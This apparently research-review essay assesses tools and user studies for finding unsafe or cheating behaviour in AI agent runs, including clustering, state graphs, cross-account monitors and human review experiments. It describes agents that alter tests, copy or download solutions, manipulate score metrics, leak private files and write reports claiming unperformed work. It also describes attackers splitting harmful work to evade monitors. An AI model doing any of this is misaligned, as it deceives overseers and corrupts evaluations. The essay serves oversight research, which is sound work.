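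This explains the gain over random order, but it also limits what the test can show about rare behaviour. Even ImpossibleBench, where bad actions were least common, had 297 of them. In the fictional log, agents altered the test file in 3 of 4,506 steps. A reviewer reading in random order would need to read about 1,127 steps on average to find the first of these, since the expected position of the first bad step is (N + 1)/(K + 1) for K bad steps among N. Hodoscope might do no better, because three points may not form a visible cluster. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss misbehaviour that occurs in only one or a few runs.

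It also needs a comparison group, and the signal weakens when every group misbehaves equally. If all 15 models had copied from the git history at the same rate, the copying would not have turned any part of the Commit0 map red. A reviewer could still find the cluster by reading the densest regions, as the ranks without comparison show.

### Recognising what the map reveals

The ranks count a bad action as soon as it appears, even if a reviewer would not recognise it. Reviewers could overlook misuse of git history because developers often have good reasons to read it. Claude Opus 4.6 called one of the "git log" actions "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after Zhong and colleagues described the exploit. This was one action and one model, but a person who saw only the command could easily make the same mistake. The rule for SWE-bench also counted any use of "git log"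 or "git show", so it could have included some harmless ones.

A reviewer who has recognised a pattern can use it to improve an automated judge. Zhong and colleagues picked six examples of cheating from Hodoscope's clusters and added them to the instructions of four judges, which then read full runs from ImpossibleBench. The judges already had instructions to look for cheating and to treat any change to the tests as unacceptable.

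| Judge | AUROC before | AUROC after | Cheating caught at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36% → 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 71% → 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86% → 58% |

The examples helped the weaker judges but hurt the best one, perhaps because they shifted its focus to the six patterns and away from other kinds of cheating. The researchers tested only one set of examples, so a better set might avoid the loss. Anyone who adds examples should retest the judge before relying on it.

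### Comparing states and transitions

The same comparison would work on a state graph. Suppose the 1,000 runs in the fictional log come from a new model, and the company also has 1,000 runs from the old model. In 10 of the old runs, the agent submitted without testing, and in none did it alter a test file. From the old model to the new one, the share of runs with the transition edit→submit rises from 1.0% to 9.7%, and the share with edit→alter test rises from 0 to 0.3%.

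Clusters of actions don't directly show the first change, because skipping a test isn't an action and so has no point on Hodoscope's map. At most, the reviewer might notice that the new model spends a slightly smaller share of its actions on testing. The state graph shows the skipped test as an arrow from "edit" to "submit", provided the graph treats an action and its result as one step.

The second change is harder to interpret. If the two models were equally likely to alter a test file, all three cases would still come from the new model one time in eight, so three against zero is weak evidence that the models differ. The three runs are still worth opening, because the reviewer can see directly that altering the test was wrong.

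The ranking method also matters. Subtracting the shares puts edit→submit far ahead of edit→alter test, at 8.7 points against 0.3. Dividing the new share by the old one would put edit→alter test first, since it never occurred before, but would also move every harmless new transition up the list. Dorsch and colleagues compared two groups of runs similarly, but they didn't measure how quickly a reviewer would find a rare unsafe act.

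Neither kind of comparison would reliably find a leak like the one in which an agent sent a customer a summary of a private file, because every action and transition in that run was common.

### Harm spread over several runs

A person who wants to use an agent for a harmful project can split the work across several accounts so that each conversation looks like ordinary engineering. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time may flag none of them.

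Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that gathers evidence across accounts. It scores each new request for suspicion and clusters it with similar ones. When a cluster contains enough moderately suspicious requests from different accounts, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. A single highly suspicious request can also trigger this review.

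In simulated traffic, the monitor detected attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor that used the same language model. It added almost no delay for about 99% of requests, because it compares each request with cluster centres rather than with every earlier conversation. It also detected some ordinary attempts to get around a model's safeguards, because attackers reused similar wording across accounts.

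The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The tests used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and a large provider would probably have far more. With more harmless requests, a cluster is more likely to contain unrelated work that looks similar.

Grouping by similarity also works better for some kinds of harm than for others. If ten runs each export 100 customer records to avoid a rule about larger exports, their steps are nearly identical and would probably share a cluster. If one run copies the customer list to a temporary folder and another sends the folder to a stranger, the two steps may have too little in common to be grouped together. Brown and colleagues found that the parts of an attack often share subtle features because they serve the same goal, but they tested only cyberattacks.

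Meerkat, which Stein, Brown and colleagues introduced in April 2026, uses an agent to investigate clusters of runs and look for sets of runs that are harmful only when taken together. The agent can read several runs before deciding, whereas a fixed ranking such as Hodoscope's leaves that work to the reviewer.

Meerkat's results on labeled runs were weak in absolute terms when there were many harmless runs for each harmful one. In one such test, its average precision was 0.142. Average precision measures how close the bad runs are to the top of a ranked list. For R bad runs, it is

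AP = (1/R) × (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + R/r_R),

where r₁ is the position of the first bad run, r₂ that of the second, and so on. If the bad runs were at positions 7, 14, 21 and so on, each term would be one seventh, for an average precision of 0.143. A score of 0.142 therefore corresponds roughly to reading six harmless runs for each harmful one.

That can still save a lot of work. A long list in random order has an average precision close to the share of runs that are bad, or about 0.01 if 1% are bad. But a reviewer couldn't treat the runs at the top of Meerkat's list as confirmed violations, or those further down as safe.

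Stein and colleagues also used Meerkat to find cheating on Terminal-Bench and on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have separately described a case that shows why comparing runs is useful. An agent called ForgeCode began by writing a file of instructions for itself. In several runs, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The maintainers set the scores of those runs to zero.

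Writing an instruction file is an ordinary first step, so a graph that labels it "write instructions" would hide the fact that the file sometimes contained an answer to the task. Comparing the file's contents across runs would reveal this. Some cheating may leave even less evidence. According to Terminal-Bench, another developer stored encrypted solutions inside its agent's program, so a trajectory might show only that the agent knew the answer.

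### Searching for a behaviour the user names

A reviewer who suspects a particular problem can search for it. Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, lets the user describe a behaviour in ordinary language and has a language model check each run for it. Its documentation gives the example of agents trying to open files that don't exist. Transluce also describes a separate step that groups the matches by cause.

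This reverses Hodoscope's order by searching first, so a rare match doesn't have to stand out among thousands of routine actions before anyone sees it. If the three altered tests were the only matches in the fictional log, a reviewer could read all three without clustering them. But a language model has to process every run, and it can miss a case or misinterpret the description.

Zhong and colleagues describe Docent as a tool for users who already have a behaviour in mind, but Transluce now also offers an agent for finding new ones. A user can ask it a broad question, such as why an agent fails on a benchmark, and get a report.

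The user can trace the report's claims back to runs through a record of the steps that produced it, but Transluce warns that each step can cite only the items it received directly. If one step summarizes the runs and the next groups the summaries, the second step can cite the summaries but not the runs. A reviewer may have to follow the record back through both steps to check a claim.

Inspect Scout, which UK AISI developed with the company Meridian Labs, also searches for named problems. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation, users can build scanners from text patterns or language models to look for problems such as a faulty test environment, a refusal, or signs that an agent knows it is being tested. Users can compare a scanner's answers with human labels to estimate how often it misses a case or raises a false alarm.

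The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had too many evaluation records to read by hand, so it used language models to search them for cheating. One kind CAISI describes is solution contamination, in which an agent solves a task using information it was not meant to have. People checked every reported case of successful cheating, but CAISI warns that the search could have missed others.

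Clusters can also help a team decide which of many known problems to look at first. In an OpenAI example, teams of agents handle car orders in 992 simulated runs. Automated checks assess each run, for example on whether the agents followed pricing rules or asked for review when they should have. The program then groups whole runs into recurring patterns to show people where to look next.

By default, a pattern needs at least 24 runs to form a cluster, or 2.4% of the total. The clusters leave out eight of the original 1,000 orders because those runs ended before the software had saved a full record. Someone looking for rare failures would want to examine those eight separately.

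The example also calculates an impact score for each run:

impact = severity × (1 + findings) × (1 + loops/4).

Severity is 1 for a completed run, 2 for a run waiting for review, and 3 for one that failed or was blocked. With two findings and no loops, a completed run scores 3 and a run waiting for review scores 6. This ranking suits a team that wants to reduce interruptions. But if the findings concerned an unauthorised payment, a reviewer who started with the highest scores would reach the run waiting for review before the completed run, in which the agent had already sent the money.

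## What reviewers do with trace summaries

The third premise in the case for state graphs is that a reviewer who is shown the evidence will notice what is wrong and respond correctly. Only a few experiments have tested anything like this with people. Most asked participants to find mistakes or look up facts, and none asked them to find an unsafe act in a pooled graph. The quick reviews with Hodoscope don't establish this premise either, because the reviewers had built the tool.

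### Mistakes people miss

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. Magentic-UI's display lists the planned steps, describes each action in words, summarizes groups of actions and keeps screenshots.

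In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical errors, the result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online cart, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The most common fault in the aquarium task, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer.

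Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the details only if something seemed off. Those who noticed a problem did not always act on it. One saw that the agent was using an unofficial website but decided to trust it anyway. In the failed pizza order, the text record listed three added items while the cart held only two. The participant believed the text, and a graph drawn from it would have repeated the error.

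A larger experiment found similar problems in programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the available checks did not catch, and participants knew the checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But when the checks failed, participants readily found the problem.

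Nobody in this experiment saw a trace summary, but a passing check resembles a green state in an outcome overlay. Both indicate success by some measure and could discourage reviewers from looking more closely.

Participants also caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that a warning makes reviewers more attentive only briefly. If it does, a reviewer working through a list of mostly false alarms could be inattentive by the time a real defect appears.

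### A flowchart, citations and a checklist

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand and asked participants whether the agent's answer to a question was correct.

- The flowchart had a node for each important action and arrows for their order, with a box around repeated work.
- The citation design was a short written justification with links to screenshots.
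- The specification was a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, plus a list of assumptions the agent had made.

All three linked to screenshots, and the full trace was always available.

| Design | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s | 2.75 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s | 2.17 |
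| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s | 2.08 |

The flowchart did worst on wrong answers and was the least popular of the three designs. The original Magentic-UI display was even less popular, with a preference rank of 3.00, but participants who also ranked the displays for checking an answer put it first and the flowchart last.

These differences are suggestive at best. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23, a gap that could be due to chance. Each design also had its own three tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. The specification may also have done better partly because participants spent an extra two minutes with it and opened the full trace twice as often as with the flowchart.

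When participants accepted a wrong answer, their most common reason was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. Another thought the flowchart could reveal an error only if a whole step rested on a wrong assumption.

However, the process did help some participants. One correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, which the task required. A graph of actions can show a missing step like this, but not a wrong number copied during an otherwise sensible step.

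### Faster and more confident

For the third study, the researchers linked a specification directly to the full trace and compared this new interface with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each interface, two of them right and two wrong. The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations and corrects for small samples. For two separate groups of answers,

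g = J × (M₁ − M₂)/s, with J ≈ 1 − 3/(4d − 1),

where M₁ is the average with the new interface, M₂ the average with the old one, s their pooled standard deviation, and d the number of answers minus two. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

For example, participants who recognised a wrong answer took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new interface and 270.8 with the old one. The pooled standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds, so the difference is −41.2/61.7 = −0.67 standard deviations. With 26 such answers, the small-sample correction J is 0.97, which gives g = −0.65.

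| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, errors found | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), errors missed | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The new interface seems to have saved time mainly when people found an error, and it made them more confident when they missed one. Only the interval for the change in confidence excludes zero, and only barely.

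The published averages also imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole gain in accuracy came from two right answers that participants rejected with the old interface. But each condition had only 24 wrong answers, so the true rates of recognising errors could still plausibly differ by 28 percentage points in either direction.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the results. Participants could use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have evened out their accuracy. The new interface also marked satisfied requirements with green check marks, which may have raised confidence. Those marks followed the agent's record, so a requirement that the record wrongly listed as met still got a check mark.

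### When a plausible process misleads

The researchers attribute this more broadly to people treating a reasonable-looking process as evidence of a correct result, although a summary of the process can hide a mistake in carrying out one step. This evidence is weaker the more often runs with wrong results also look reasonable. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable in 90% of runs with right answers and 80% of runs with wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable-looking process should then raise a reviewer's confidence in the answer only from 50% to 53%.

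This explanation applies to some uses of pooled state graphs better than others. The flowchart showed a single run, so participants had nothing to compare it with. A pooled graph of the fictional log shows the three transitions into "alter test" next to 1,200 into "test", and that contrast might prompt a reviewer to look closer. An unsafe act with its own clearly named state, such as "create fake account", also gives the reviewer more evidence of a problem than a wrong price inside an ordinary step does.

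The explanation applies more directly to unsafe runs that follow a normal path. In the example of the leaked summary of a private file, every transition occurred 501 times. A reviewer might see those counts as further evidence that the path was acceptable, which would make a pooled graph more misleading than a flowchart of one run. No experiment has tested this prediction. Even the size of the original effect is uncertain, because the participants in these studies came from one company, used one agent and looked for wrong answers.

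Language models can also notice an action without recognising what is wrong with it. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task in which an agent's score was the share of listed orders it had completed. The agent could raise its score by adding irrelevant orders and completing them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read records of 30 runs in which this happened. It usually described the extra orders correctly but flagged none of the runs, even when its instructions defined manipulation as raising the score without real progress. If a person reasoned the same way, giving "add irrelevant order" its own state in the graph would not be enough for them to recognise the manipulation.

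### Where visual summaries helped

Three other user studies found clear benefits from visual tools. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a flow of icons and marks failed actions in red. Twenty participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. They answered half with VibeTrace and half with the native log of OpenCode, the coding tool that VibeTrace extends.

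*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a display with a typed list of events, a timeline and separate tabs for files and terminal output. Like a state graph, the display is meant to make long runs readable. Eight participants answered questions about two runs, one with AgentGUI and one with the standard dashboard for the Hermes agent.

In *Graphectory Viewer*, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) tested an interactive version of the Graphectory graph for coding agents. Five participants had ten minutes with each tool to search a set of 25 runs for those with particular features.

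| Tool | Participants | Baseline | Correct with baseline | Correct with tool | Average time per question |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VibeTrace | 20 | OpenCode's native log | 76% | 95% | 99.7 → 44.0 s |
| AgentGUI | 8 | Hermes Dashboard | 80% | 93% | 145 → 90 s |
| Graphectory Viewer | 5 | SWE-agent's command-line viewer | 8% | 84% | – |

The improvements in accuracy and time with VibeTrace and AgentGUI were statistically significant. They are good evidence that a better display helps people find information in a run and, in VibeTrace's case, locate errors.

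These results are compatible with those of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues because the tasks were different. A participant who has to choose where an error occurred knows what kind of thing to look for, while a reviewer checking for unsafe acts doesn't know whether there is anything to find. In interviews, VibeTrace's users also seemed to want answers to specific questions more than a complete account of the run. That is a sensible way to use such a tool, but it misses conduct that nobody thought to ask about.

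In one VibeTrace example, the red nodes marked a rate limit, a command with too many arguments and a call to an unavailable tool. Software can mark such failures automatically, but nothing would turn red if an agent emailed a private file to a stranger, because the tool call usually succeeds.

The Graphectory Viewer result is the most dramatic but the least well supported. One task was to find a run with a command repeated at least 20 times, and another was to find a tool output longer than 20,000 characters. A short script could do both. Every participant also used the command-line viewer first, so practice may have helped them with the graph. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge that the order was fixed and that the tasks may have favoured visual search.

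In one run used in AgentGUI's study, an agent had to write a prompt for answering medical questions, and it broke its instructions by putting the answers to the practice questions into the prompt. The agent scored 100% on those questions but 42% on the final test. Four participants read this run, two with each interface. This could have tested oversight directly, but Zhao and colleagues report only how well participants answered the comprehension questions, not whether they noticed the cheating.

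Users mostly rate graphs favourably. *TraceView* (2026) surveyed five users and found a median rating of 5 out of 5 for efficiency compared with raw logs, but their ratings of whether they could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5. Experts in *Graph of Trace* (2026) gave its display of scientific agents 4.43 for interpretability and raw records 2.51 for usability. Neither result shows that users found more errors. Participants in the Magentic-UI study became more confident but did not find more errors.

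*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is the tool closest to a pooled graph. It lines up repeated runs of one task by the milestones they share, such as obtaining a database's structure, and lets a developer inspect the actions that led to each one. Its evaluation consisted of a case study and expert interviews. Developers consulted during the design wanted to see rare paths and the original logs. They also preferred milestones that recur across runs, so an unsafe act that happened once would probably not become a milestone. A reviewer would then find it only by opening the actions between two milestones.

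### What agents report about themselves

Without a graph, many reviewers rely on the agent's own final message. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such messages with software logs from a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The typical session contained 59 actions, and the typical message made four claims. On average, a message mentioned 9.4% of the session's actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct from the message alone how many actions of each type the agent had taken, its average F1 score was 0.20.

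Some claims in agents' reports have no matching action in the log. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only commands that read and searched files. Another reported pushing its changes to a shared repository, but its log contained no push. These unsupported claims are a greater problem than leaving out most actions, which keeps a report shorter than the log.

The researchers hand-checked 99 claims that simple rules had been unable to match to actions. They found support in the log for 36, while a language model accepted 66, which shows that a model checking an agent's report can accept too many claims. The figures do not give the overall rate of false claims, because these were the difficult cases.

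Reports also tended to resemble plans that agents had abandoned. Agents left out an average of 28% of their planned steps, and the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (rank correlation 0.55). The method itself may produce part of this correlation, because both measures depend on how well a text matches the log. The correlation remained after the researchers accounted for the lengths of the plan, log and report.

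A graph computed from logged actions avoids some of these problems. The software records each tool call, so an agent can't add a test to the graph by claiming to have run one. The graph can also cover the whole run. Jyu and colleagues reduced 3,973 coding runs, averaging 35,664 lines each, to graphs of about 35 nodes, with each node linked to the original steps. But if the labels come from the agent's own descriptions, its false claims can still enter the graph.

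A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. In one of Kezendirane's examples, an agent had to process six orders. It processed three, removed the other three from the list that determined its score, and submitted a report that was literally true. A graph of the agent's actions would show the three removals if its labels distinguished them from ordinary changes to the list.

Accurate computed evidence does not always improve judgments. Kezendirane gave monitors the full log, then added a mechanically derived account of what each action had changed. With one prompt, the added account increased the number of attempts to manipulate the score that a small Llama model caught from 10 of 14 to 13, but it also increased the model's false alarms on honest failures from 10 of 35 to 20. With the same prompt, Gemini's catches fell from 10 to 6.

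*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a graph. A program uses fixed rules to group the steps of a single run by task and link each request to the agent's actions and replies. A language model then reads the graph and looks for decisions the user should check. On 100 real coding sessions, the graph improved seven of eight models' scores for identifying such decisions by about 0.01 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correct answers came from decisions that users had later objected to, so the test resembles real oversight. But the readers were models, and people might use the graph differently.

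### The missing trial

A search in December 2026 found no trial in which people looked for planted unsafe acts with and without a state graph. The nearest study, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had 48 participants supervise agents on live websites using one of four approaches. The approach had a more reliable effect on how often participants encountered problematic actions than on whether they corrected them once visible. Approaches in which the user reviewed a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with equally large gains in stopping those that occurred. Whether participants intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgment.

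*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) found in interviews with 17 experienced developers that oversight included setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. A graph of finished runs helps directly only with reviewing the result.

A trial of state graphs would need to give two groups of reviewers the same runs, the same time and the same text search, but only one group the graph. Some of the unsafe acts planted in the runs should add an unusual step, which the graph could help reviewers notice. Others should follow a common path, because reviewers who see a familiar path in the graph could be falsely reassured. Most runs should be safe, so that the researchers can count false accusations as well as missed acts.

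Such a study would also need to be larger than the existing ones. Researchers would need about 90 judgments of unsafe runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 70% in the share of unsafe acts found, and more if each person made several judgments. The third Magentic-UI study had 24 judgments of wrong answers for each interface.
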